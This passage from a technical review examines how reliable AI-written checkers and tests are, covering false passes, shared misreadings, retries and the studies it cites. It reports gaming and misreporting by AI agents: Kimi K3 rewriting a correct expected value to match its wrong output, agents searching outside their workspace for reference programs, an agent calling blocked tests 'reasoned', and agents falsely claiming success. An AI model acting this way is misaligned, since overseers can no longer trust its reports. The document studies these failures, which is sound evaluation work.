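| IFBench (instruction following) | 300 | 39.5 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

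The first set of checker functions for AIME scored the same as a checker that rejects every answer, so much of the gain on AIME may come from repairing a set that failed everything. On IFBench, even the final set scored only three points higher than a checker that rejects every answer.

The scores after the search are also too optimistic. The program chose each set for its F1 on the same labeled outputs that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then used to score it, and they reported the best of several settings for α, β and γ. The last column is a fairer test, but it still uses the same problems, so we don't know how well the checkers would work on new ones.

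On function calling, the search did not improve GPT-5.4's checkers on the other model's outputs, where their score stayed at 49.7. The score of GPT-5.4 mini's checkers fell slightly, from 49.7 to 46.1. For four of the five models, the first set of checkers scored exactly 49.7, which is what a checker that always gives the same verdict would score if about 99% of the outputs had the same label. The comparison may therefore be of little use for judging how such checkers handle an ordinary mix of outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checkers did transfer, scoring 74.3, although they had scored 96.4 on the original outputs.

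A search guided only by labels can also add checks that the task does not justify. The best set of functions for AIME rejects any solution that uses the word "try" 12 or more times. The best set for function calling rejects a closing message that contains "could not find" or "unable to book", so it would fail an agent that truthfully said it was unable to book a sold-out flight. Such phrases may predict errors in one model's outputs, but the tasks do not prohibit them, so the developer still needs to trace each condition to the request.

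The AIME set also compares the solution's answer with a "reference answer". In the method's design, a separate model call fills in such fields before the Python code runs. The code is deterministic, but its verdict can still depend on whether that model fills in the right answer.

### What a few human labels buy

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used 60 to 300 labels per benchmark, but a developer can learn a lot from far fewer. The first output labeled correct is the most valuable because it exposes any checker that rejects everything. Further labels are most useful if they cover different approaches to the task.

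Measuring a checker's error rate takes more labels. If a checker accepts ten out of ten independent correct outputs, its true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 correct outputs and no rejections, the upper limit is about 10%, and with 60 it is about 5%. The same limits apply to false passes on wrong outputs, if those outputs resemble the wrong outputs that agents produce in practice.

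Setting some labels aside also helps, because a developer who uses every label to repair the checker has none left to test the repaired version. EvalGen's 16 grades per data set helped select better assertions, but 16 is too few to split between repair and testing.

### Without labels or a correct output

Often the developer has only the request. Some tests are still possible, because the untouched starting state is wrong for most requests, and a program can withhold evidence without having the correct answer. However, a checker that rejects everything would pass every test that uses only wrong outputs.

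The best solution is to produce a correct output by doing the task in a test environment, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for the retail exchange. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, shows why a correct result is valuable. Of its 135 original final checkers, 76 referred only to values that the run had computed. Such a checker can confirm that an agent's numbers agree with one another, but not that they are correct. The researchers therefore built the correct values into the checkers. In a later mutation test, the checkers caught 5,534 changes to values in the runs. Comparison with the correct run caught another 6,394, and 5,929 remained undetected.

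If nobody can do the task reliably, agreement among several attempts is a weaker substitute. ConVerTest, by Taherkhani and colleagues, runs generated tests against several solutions and depends on the quality of those solutions. Without the step in which the model revises its solutions, the procedure discarded more valid tests, and the share of planted faults that the remaining tests caught fell by 3–6 percentage points.

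A developer can also look at the pattern of verdicts. *CodeMidas* (2026), a system that turns existing code into training tasks, has a strong model attempt each task several times. It keeps only tasks with both passes and failures, since uniform verdicts may mean the task is very easy or very hard, or the checker is faulty. For a single user's request, several failures in a row are a reason to inspect the checker before asking the agent to try again. A mixture of passes and failures is some evidence that the checker works, but it could still be passing the wrong attempts.

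### How much execution budget to reserve

The travel checker needs about 12 test runs: one correct output, three variants, six broken outputs, the untouched state and one run with missing evidence. *VerifierBench* sets a limit of 20 runs per task, which would leave eight for exploring the environment and none for repeating the tests after a repair. GPT-6-astra often exceeded this limit in Claude Code as well as in Pi, on 21 of 127 tasks at low reasoning effort and 98 at high effort.

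Yin and colleagues recommend reserving part of the budget for testing the final version, since a repair can break something that worked before. For the travel checker, that means at least 12 runs. Testing on saved copies of the environment uses much less of the budget. After Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the retail exchange once, it built a local stand-in that returned the recorded result and tested its checker on six examples without using the real environment. These tests cover the checker's logic, but at least one test should use the real environment, in case the stand-in behaves differently.

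A test that could not run should count as missing. Claude Opus 4.8's other checker for the same exchange accepted no correct solutions. In its closing message after writing that checker, the model described the tests as "reasoned, since local exec is blocked".

### Which steps have evidence behind them

The best evidence concerns correct and wrong examples. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, write training tasks with a checker for each one. They compared three filters, then labeled 50 agent runs by hand for each:

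| The filter kept a task if | Share of tasks kept | Effect on the checkers' errors |
|---|---|---|
| The checker ran | 47.7% | Starting point |
| The checker also passed an example solution | 9.5% | Far fewer false rejections, more false passes |
| The checker also failed three wrong solutions | 5.2% | No false passes in the 50 runs |

False passes increased with the second filter because a checker that accepts nearly everything also accepts the example solution. Such checkers were rare at first, but they made up a larger share of the checkers that remained after filtering. A developer should therefore test a checker on both correct and wrong outputs. Many false rejections remained even after the third filter, mostly because the instructions left out necessary information. One request, for example, was to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which. Zhou and colleagues could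 discard such a task, but a developer with a real request has to ask the user.

There is less evidence for testing checkers only on wrong outputs. *Veritas* reports an experiment in which the system tested its checkers on artificial wrong outputs. The change was not adopted because it did not show a significant and repeatable improvement, though the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

*Veritas* includes a brief trial run of each new checker. On most of its benchmarks with executable tasks, a checker gets one rewrite if it crashes or passes an output known to be wrong, and the new version replaces the old one only if it shows neither problem in its own trial run. All the harnesses in the comparison used this step, so the results do not show how much it helps.

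Yin and colleagues advise developers to trace every condition, try permitted variants and reserve budget, but they did not test this advice. The argument for these steps is that they would have exposed specific faults, such as the ban on `__init__.py` files and the missing banking tool. Nobody has measured how many faulty checkers the steps would catch in ordinary use, or how often a developer following them would remove a condition that the task needed.

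## When the checks share the agent's mistakes

Testing a checker on known outputs works only if someone knows what a correct output is. If the agent, the checker and the test outputs are all based on the same misreading of the request, every test can pass even though the agent's output is wrong.

Suppose the travel user has two trips in March and two in June, and booked the June trips in early March. The agent takes "my two March bookings" to mean the bookings made in March, so it cancels the June trips. It then writes the checker with the June booking numbers in the `to_cancel` set, so the comparison of the other bookings finds no change. The refunds in the file match the booking system, the rows are in order and the total is right. All six criteria pass. If the same agent also prepares a "correct" output for testing the checker, it will cancel the June trips there too.

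Adding tests does little about this. Suppose the agent has misread a request. Let *s* be the probability that the author of the tests misread it in the same way, in which case no test exposes the mistake. Otherwise each test exposes it with probability *d*, independently of the rest. The probability that the wrong work passes *n* tests is then

P(false pass) = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *s* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5 (invented numbers), one test lets the mistake through 65% of the time and five tests let it through 32% of the time. Adding more tests can't bring this below 30%. When one agent writes both the work and the tests from a single reading, *s* is close to 1. Its tests can still catch slips, such as a wrong variable name, but they can't catch a misreading.

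### Wrong programs that passed their authors' checks

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied what agents had checked before submitting wrong programs. The 17 tasks came from finite element analysis, which calculates how structures bend, stretch or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. Self-checking is hard here because a program can run without errors and return plausible numbers while computing the wrong thing. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two harnesses. One harness, SimpleAgent, accepted a submission only if the agent's latest code run had ended without an error.

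The agents submitted 926 programs, and comparison with reference programs showed that 249 of them were wrong. The agents had done some checking in all 249 cases. The researchers distinguished six kinds of failure in that checking, and a single submission could show several:

| Failure | Submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver for moving structures only on a cube aligned with the axes. The solver failed on a distorted shape. |
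| Generic checks | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix and other general properties as confirmation that its solver was right. |
| Error shared by program and tests | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results. |
| Test altered to fit | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output. |
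| Untested late edit | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the new version without testing it. |
| Weak assertions | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was testing, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

Kimi K3 misinterpreted a parameter, which is the same kind of mistake as the one with the cancelled June trips. Its program passed its own tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks. At least one of the two most common failures occurred in 220 of the 249 cases. These failures may often have a similar origin, since an agent that doesn't think of distorted shapes when it writes a solver is unlikely to think of them when it writes the tests. Generic checks are tempting because they need no expected answer. In the travel example, "the total equals the sum of the rows" is one such check, and it holds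 for both the June and the March refunds.

The late edits are easier to prevent. Fourteen of the 15 occurred in SimpleAgent, which checked that the latest run had ended without an error but didn't check that the agent was submitting the code it had run. A harness can prevent this by testing the exact file it submits.

These percentages are shares of failed work, not a false-pass rate, which would also require counting the wrong drafts that the agents' tests caught and the agents then repaired. The percentages also don't show that poor coverage caused the failures, because the researchers did not classify the checks on the 677 correct programs, and those checks may have covered just as little.

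Models also assigned the labels. Three of them (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) read each run alongside the reference program, and they chose identical sets of labels in only 104 cases. GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145. It tended to add labels, so every kind of failure is more common in the final count than in the three judges' verdicts. Shared errors, for example, rose from 23.4% to 28.5%. The three judges agreed fairly well on shared errors, with a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers reviewed more than 20 runs by hand to define the categories but did not report a human check of the final labels.

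### More tests from the same agent

If agents' tests often miss the agents' own mistakes, asking for more of them should help little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, tested this on 500 issues from real Python projects. They analyzed 5,000 runs, of which 3,000 used the ordinary prompt. In the other 2,000, they told two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none:

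| Model | New instruction | Issues on which the agent started or stopped writing tests as told | Solved with the ordinary prompt | Solved with the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 |

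None of the differences in issues solved is statistically significant, but the tests may still help. Both models that had to work without new tests solved fewer issues, and the 95% interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 6.4 percentage points fewer to 1.2 more. Chen and colleagues warn that the results do not establish equal effectiveness. The effect on token use was clearer, with Kimi K2 Thinking using 49% fewer input tokens without the new test files.

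The contents of the test files suggest why they made so little difference. In runs that solved the issue, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about five assertions, which check a condition automatically, and 20 statements that printed a value. A printed value shows what a program does, but the agent that wrote the program still has to decide whether the value is right. For each of the five models whose files the researchers analyzed, more than half of the assertions compared a result with an exact expected value. If the agent worked out that value from its own understanding of the issue, the assertion would repeat any misunderstanding.

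The experiment concerned only new test files, so agents that wrote none could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code. The models date from 2025, and each ran only once per issue and prompt. GPT-5.2's outcome changed on 54 issues between two such runs. With the new instruction, it solved 27 that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved.

### Giving the tests to a second agent

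Hamdi and colleagues tried separating the two jobs. One agent, the coder, wrote the program, and another, the tester, decided when to submit it. Both received the task description, but each saw only part of the other's work:

| | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of the program | Yes | No, only a compiled version that it could run |
| Coder's conversation and reasoning | Yes | No |
| Tests | Only the names of those that failed | Yes |
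| Written feedback | Received it | Wrote it |

The tester's check was therefore independent, but not strictly so, because the tester could see how the program behaved before writing more tests. Its tests ran again on every new version unless the tester rewrote or removed them.

In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a solver for a rubber-like material and checked it against a case with a known exact solution. The largest discrepancy was about 10⁻¹¹. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, tried other loads and shapes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which left four failures. Astra then shifted the whole boundary sideways, which should have moved every point by the same amount, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had written by then and the benchmark's own checks.

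The researchers ran each pairing 85 times. The last column estimates how often three attempts at the same task would all succeed, which is a measure of consistency:

| Arrangement | Correct programs, of 85 | Three successes out of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone, single response | 70 | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone, single response | 74 | 79.4% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 75 | 84.7% |
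| Astra codes, Fable tests | 79 | 88.8% |

The pairs were more consistent than either model alone, but the comparison doesn't show that the separate tester was the reason. The models working alone had to answer in one response without running any code, while the pairs could run code, make many more model calls and use two different models. Running and revising code can bring a gain of similar size without a second agent. It raised Claude Opus 5's consistency from 65.9% to 77.1%, though it didn't improve GPT-5.6 Luna's. A fair test would compare the pairs with Astra and Fable working alone, each testing its own code on the same budget, and with pairs that used one model in both roles. Hamdi and colleagues did neither, and they call the trial exploratory. With Fable as the coder, the pair produced only one more correct program than Fable had alone.

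The testers approved a program in all 170 runs, and 16 of those programs were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 came from two tasks that required the same difficult component, a set of formulas for a triangular piece of a plate. One task was to write these formulas, and the other was to calculate how a plate bends, with no helper code. The pairs got the plate task right in three of ten runs, but in all ten when the researchers supplied the formulas. The surviving errors were therefore concentrated in a component that the coder often got wrong and the tester failed to check properly.

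That happened even though both models could write good tests for these formulas. In another part of the study, models wrote tests without seeing any program, and a test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty version the researchers had prepared. All of Astra's and Fable's tests for the formulas succeeded. But those prompts described what each test should examine, while the tester in a pair had to decide that itself. The prepared faults may also have been easier to detect than the coders' actual mistakes.

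The same part of the study shows that the best coder isn't necessarily the best tester. Fable was the best of 15 models at writing programs, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs 54.1% of the time, and 74.3% of its tests succeeded. Astra had the best tests, at 82.6%. The pair with Fable as the tester still did better, with 79 correct programs to the other pair's 75. Either these scores poorly predict how a model will perform in a pair, or the difference is due to chance.

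### Separate authors can make the same mistake

Engineers faced the problem of shared errors decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method is most reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more.

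Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if they had failed independently at the rates observed. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

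Knight and Leveson suspected that the shared faults arose because some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They judged that none of these faults came from ambiguities in the specification, which an earlier experiment had already exposed. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. If Knight and Leveson were right about the cause, asking the user a question or two to clarify the request will prevent some shared errors, but not those caused by the difficulty of the work.

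Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. Of 69 attempts across five harnesses and three programming languages, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs then made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different harnesses did not prevent shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs from different harnesses, both programs had some failures, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

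Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. An agent that made this mistake and then wrote its own tests would probably calculate the expected results from the wrong circle too.

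Combining programs still helped. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removes a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but if two make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one.

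### How often different models are wrong together

A developer who has a second model write the checks needs to know how often that model will repeat the first model's errors. Nobody has measured this directly for checkers of user requests, but researchers have measured it for programs and exam questions.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 competition problems. They compared the benefit of majority voting with the benefit it would have brought if the programs had failed independently:

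| Where the programs came from | Share of the possible benefit, three programs | Share of the possible benefit, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% | 44% |

Using different models therefore helped, but it achieved less than half of the possible benefit. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. If this carries over to checking, using another model will avoid more shared errors than telling the model that did the work to act as a strict tester. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are the cases testers rely on to find faults.

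Programs that fail different tests can share the same error. Nogueira and colleagues inspected 34 partly correct programs for one problem and found 16 different patterns of failed tests, most of which came from a single error. The programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. A developer who saw only the test results might have thought the programs were failing independently. The study did not include the largest models available.

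On questions with fixed answers, models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two collections of benchmark results. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, about twice the baseline rate or more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were both wrong gave the same answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of its 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote was wrong on about 14% of the questions even though at least one model had the right answer.

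Stronger models may fail on the same inputs as other models less often, but give the same wrong answer more often when both fail. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked at cases where both models had failed, and found that the more accurate models agreed more in their wrong answers. Both findings matter for checkers, because a shared mistake causes a false pass only when the model that writes the checker gets the same request wrong in the same way as the agent.

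An ambiguous request may be more like a multiple-choice exam question than a programming problem, because there are few ways to get it wrong. If "March bookings" has only two plausible readings, any two models that misread it have chosen the same wrong one. A long calculation can go wrong in many ways, so two models that both make a mistake are more likely to disagree, which at least alerts the developer.

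### Favoring one's own work

A model may also judge its own work too favorably. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks from the group's own work, and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A coded check is less affected by this preference than a model judge, because code that compares two numbers gives the same result whoever wrote the file. But if the model that did the work also decides what to compare and when it has tested enough, the preference can still affect the verdict.

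An agent may try to pass a check without doing the task. In preliminary runs of the finite element study, Hamdi and colleagues saw agents search outside their workspace for the reference programs.

### Why self-checks and separate checks err in opposite directions

Shared mistakes produce false passes. Yet the separately written checkers in *VerifierBench* mostly erred the other way, towards false rejections. Part of the explanation is that two authors can read a request differently, while one author usually has only one reading:

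| | Checker's author reads the request correctly | Checker's author misreads it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads it correctly | Correct pass | False rejection |
| Agent misreads it | Correct fail | False pass if the misreading is the same, otherwise usually a fail |

Suppose an agent misreads 10% of requests and otherwise makes no mistakes. If it writes its own checker from the same reading, the checker falsely passes 10% of its outputs and falsely rejects none. Now suppose a separate author writes the checker and independently misreads 10% of requests. The checker falsely rejects 9% of the outputs (0.9 × 0.1) and falsely passes at most 1% (0.1 × 0.1). The author misreads requests as often as the agent does, but most of the author's mistakes show up as false rejections.

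Feedback adds to this effect. An agent that sees one of its tests fail will change the program or the test until the test passes. If the program was right and the test wrong, this removes a false rejection. If the program was wrong, the agent may fix it or change the test to match it, as Kimi K3 did with the expected stress. A false pass gives the agent no reason to change anything, so it remains. The models that wrote checkers for *VerifierBench* had no such feedback, so nothing alerted GPT-6-astra to its mistaken ban on changing `__init__.py` files.

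An agent also has access to which file it saved, how it wrote the dates and which tools it used, so a checker it writes is unlikely to reject its output over such details. A separate author has to anticipate every form of output the request permits, and each form it overlooks can cause a false rejection.

Some of the contrast may come from how researchers chose their cases. *VerifierBench* uses wrong outputs that its researchers constructed, so few are likely to contain a misreading that the checker's author shared. The finite element study classified the checking only in runs that ended with a wrong program, so it could not have found a check that rejected a correct one. Nobody has yet run self-written and separately written checkers on the same set of real outputs. Separately written checks can also be too lenient, as when the quantum-program tests accepted many wrong programs.

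A separate checker can also become biased in the same way as a self-check if the agent keeps revising its work until the checker approves. In the coder-tester trial, all 170 runs ended with an approval, so the only wrong final verdicts were the 16 false passes. Any mistaken test had either disappeared during the revisions or led the coder to change its program to satisfy it.

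## What a pass or a failure is worth

A checker's acceptance and rejection rates describe outputs that someone has already judged right or wrong. A user sees the checker's verdict but does not know whether the output is right. To calculate the chance that it is, the user needs both the checker's rates and the agent's success rate on this kind of task.

### From the checker's rates to a probability

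Let *p* be the agent's success rate, *a* the checker's acceptance rate and *r* its rejection rate. Right outputs that pass make up *pa* of all outputs, and wrong outputs that pass make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Dividing the right passes by all passes gives the chance that a passed output is right:

P(right | pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

The same reasoning for failures gives:

P(right | fail) = *p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*)

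Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the checker has GPT-6-astra's average rates from *VerifierBench*, 67.4% and 94.6%. For 1,000 outputs, the formulas give these numbers (the few undecided results count as failures):

| | Checker passes it | Checker fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 539 | 261 | 800 |
| Wrong outputs | 11 | 189 | 200 |
| Share that is right | 98% | 58% | 80% |

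A pass raises the chance that the output is right from 80% to 98%. A failure lowers it only to 58%, so most of the failed outputs are right. The checker is still useful for choosing which outputs to inspect. A user who reads only the 450 failures out of 1,000 outputs finds 189 of the 200 wrong ones. But a program that discards every failed output also discards 261 right ones.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A success rate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. A pass multiplies the odds by *a*/(1 − *r*), here about 12.5, which makes them 50 to 1. A fail multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/*r*, here about 0.34, which leaves them at roughly 1.4 to 1. With the same checker, the verdicts mean different things for different agents:

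| Agent's success rate | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance of being right after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 8% |
| 50% | 93% | 26% |
| 80% | 98% | 58% |
| 95% | 99.6% | 87% |

If the agent rarely succeeds at a task, a fail is almost certainly correct, but about a quarter of the passes are wrong. If the agent almost always succeeds, a fail more often comes from a fault in the checker. The success rate should come from graded outputs on similar tasks, since agents can greatly overestimate how often they will succeed.

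### Why so many failed outputs are right

Most of the 261 false rejections come from checkers that reject every output, which made up about 31% of GPT-6-astra's checkers in one of the runs that Yin and colleagues studied. Without them, the two rates are near 97% and 92%, and the share of failed outputs that are actually right falls from 58% to about 11%. The share of passed outputs that are right stays at 98%, because the excluded checkers never passed anything.

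The 11% figure is illustrative, because it combines the count of all-reject checkers from one set of records with rates from another, and those rates are averages over very different tasks. Archived records from the main test imply that about 29% of the checkers were all-reject, which would raise the figure to 17%. In either case, a developer who has seen a checker pass one correct output has much more reason to trust it when it later fails an output.

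The type of task also matters. The table applies GPT-6-astra's rates for each type to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time:

| Task type | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | Right after a pass | Right after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | 92.8% | 90.2% | 97% | 24% |
| State | 31.0% | 98.1% | 98% | 74% |
| Code | 78.3% | 97.5% | 99% | 47% |

The travel request is a state task because the agent has to change records in a booking system. If nobody has tested the checker, a failed check lowers the chance that the work is right only from 80% to 74%.

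Acceptance was also low on 33 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. *Veritas* reports that checkers written in ordinary harnesses accepted 30–42% of the reference solutions, and its own checkers accepted 45%. Some of the harnesses often produced no working checker, and a missing verdict counted as an error.

Missing verdicts need separate treatment because an undecided output can be more likely to be correct than a failed one. DeepSeek V4 Pro's checkers in *VerifierBench* gave no valid verdict on 16% of the correct outputs and 9% of the wrong ones. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, about 88% of the undecided outputs would be correct, compared with 51% of the failed ones. If a developer counted the undecided outputs as failures, 62% of the combined group would be correct.

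### Code and judges err in different directions

*AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of checkers for web agents, compared generated programs with a model judge on the same records of the state before and after each run. The records included 99 failed outcomes and 36 successful ones, and each method had twelve model calls. The last two columns again assume an agent with 80% success:

| Method | Accepted right outcomes | Passed wrong outcomes | Right after a pass | Right after a fail |
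|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated program | 77.8% | 3.5% | 99% | 48% |
| Model judge | 98.6% | 31.7% | 93% | 8% |

On these figures, a pass from the program is stronger evidence than a pass from the judge, but a fail from the program is weaker evidence than one from the judge. When the program fails an outcome that the judge passes, the outcome is right about 74% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. The developer should therefore inspect the program before asking the agent to redo anything.

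A pass from a weak judge may be only slight evidence that the agent was right. In the retail test in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, the agent was right in 40% of the runs, and a pass from the judge raised the chance only to 58%. The judge's rejections were still useful: the agent wrongly claimed success in 21% of all runs, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that without the rejections the share would have been 57%.

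### When passes are less reliable

An agent's own mistakes may pass more often than the constructed errors in *VerifierBench*, especially if the agent also wrote the checks. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right outputs but also 40% of the agent's own mistakes (both numbers are assumptions). If the agent gets 80% of its outputs right, 720 right and 80 wrong outputs pass out of 1,000. A pass then raises the chance that an output is right from 80% to only 90%, compared with 98% in the first calculation.

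Small false-rejection rates add up across several checkers. If six checkers each accept 97% of correct outputs and their errors are independent, only 83% of correct outputs will pass all six. About 15% will fail exactly one check, and about 1% will fail two or more. A single failure is therefore ambiguous, but two are much better evidence of a fault if they have separate causes. If both checkers read dates with the same broken function, for example, the second failure adds no evidence.

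The six checkers can't catch an error that none of their criteria covers. Suppose that 40 of the 200 wrong outputs are wrong only because the agent replaced the user's saved payment card, which none of the six travel criteria covers. These 40 would pass as often as right outputs do. Even if the checkers caught all the other 160 wrong outputs, only 800 in every 840 passes would be right, or 95%. Adding a seventh criterion that covers the saved card can raise this figure, but improving the code for the existing six can't.

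### Retrying until something passes

Suppose an agent cannot do a task at all, and each attempt has an 8% chance of a false pass, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

P(pass within *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − 0.08)ⁿ

After ten attempts, this is 57%, and every one of those passes is false. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which gives the general formula, notes that reliability figures for agents usually leave out the number of retries. It also warns that the false-pass rate may rise from one attempt to the next if the agent learns what satisfies the check. But an agent that repeats the same mistake may get the same verdict every time, so further attempts would add little risk.

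A developer usually doesn't know which tasks the agent can do. Suppose it always gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right and never manages the other 200. The checker accepts 90% of right outputs and passes 8% of wrong ones, independently each time, and the agent retries whatever fails:

| Attempt | Right outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | Share of these passes that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 720 | 16 | 98% |
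| Second | 72 | 15 | 83% |
| Third | 7 | 14 | 35% |

The checker is equally accurate on every attempt, but the tasks that remain are increasingly the ones the agent can't do. After ten attempts, about 800 right and 113 wrong outputs have passed, so 12% of passes are false. A user who reads only "passed" can't tell whether an output passed on the first attempt or the third, so the report should include the number of attempts.

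In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this pattern in programs written by language models. For each HumanEval problem, they drew solutions until one passed the benchmark's original tests, then used a larger set of tests to judge whether it was correct. A correct solution earned one point, a false pass lost between zero and eight points, and a problem with no passing solution scored zero. When a false pass lost four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for computing time. The models solved the easy problems in the first few attempts, and passes on the remaining problems were more often false.

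Their scoring system implies a simple stopping rule. If a right output scores 1 point, a false pass loses *c* points, and the next pass has probability *q* of being right, accepting it adds *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) points on average. This is positive only if *q* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 4, the threshold is 80%, so in the table above a second attempt is worthwhile but a third is not. If the penalty is large enough, even the first attempt lowers the expected score.

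Stroebl and colleagues also show that a weak model can't always match a strong one by making more attempts. If only 70% of the weak model's passing solutions are correct, unlimited attempts won't beat a strong model that is correct 75% of the time on its first try. The models they tested are old, but this argument doesn't depend on which models are used. The tests in their study were written by humans and rejected no correct solutions. The researchers left open how the results would change with generated tests, which can also reject correct solutions.

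### Later work on retries and repeated checks

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula that includes false rejections. Let *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) be the chance that a single attempt passes. If the attempts at a task are independent, and the system picks at random among those that pass, the chance that it delivers a right output after *n* attempts is

P(right output delivered) = (*pa*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

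The first factor is the chance that a passed output is right, and the second is the chance that anything passes. More attempts increase only the second. With GPT-6-astra's rates and a task that the agent gets right 10% of the time, a single attempt delivers a right output 7% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. With ten attempts, those figures rise to 41% and 30%, and nothing passes in the remaining 29% of cases.

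Filtering can hurt when an agent has only one attempt. For one agent's repairs to real software, withholding every repair that a model judge scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small set of graded outputs to choose its settings, applied no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more. This suggests that when a user's only output fails the check, it should be delivered with a warning instead of withheld.

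Iyengar also found that tests miss a larger share of stronger models' mistakes. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's passing solution can still be more likely to be right, because the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong model were right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, and that the tests accepted every right solution. Then about 97% of the strong model's passing solutions would be right, and about 88% of the weak model's. Still, a developer who switches to a new agent can't assume that the checker's false-pass rate will stay the same.

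Asking a judge again may not help either. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. A pass by majority vote was therefore slightly weaker evidence than a pass from one call. Nine calls did help on graduate-level science questions, where fewer wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges. With 16 attempts per question, they added 3.3 percentage points to the share of right answers delivered.

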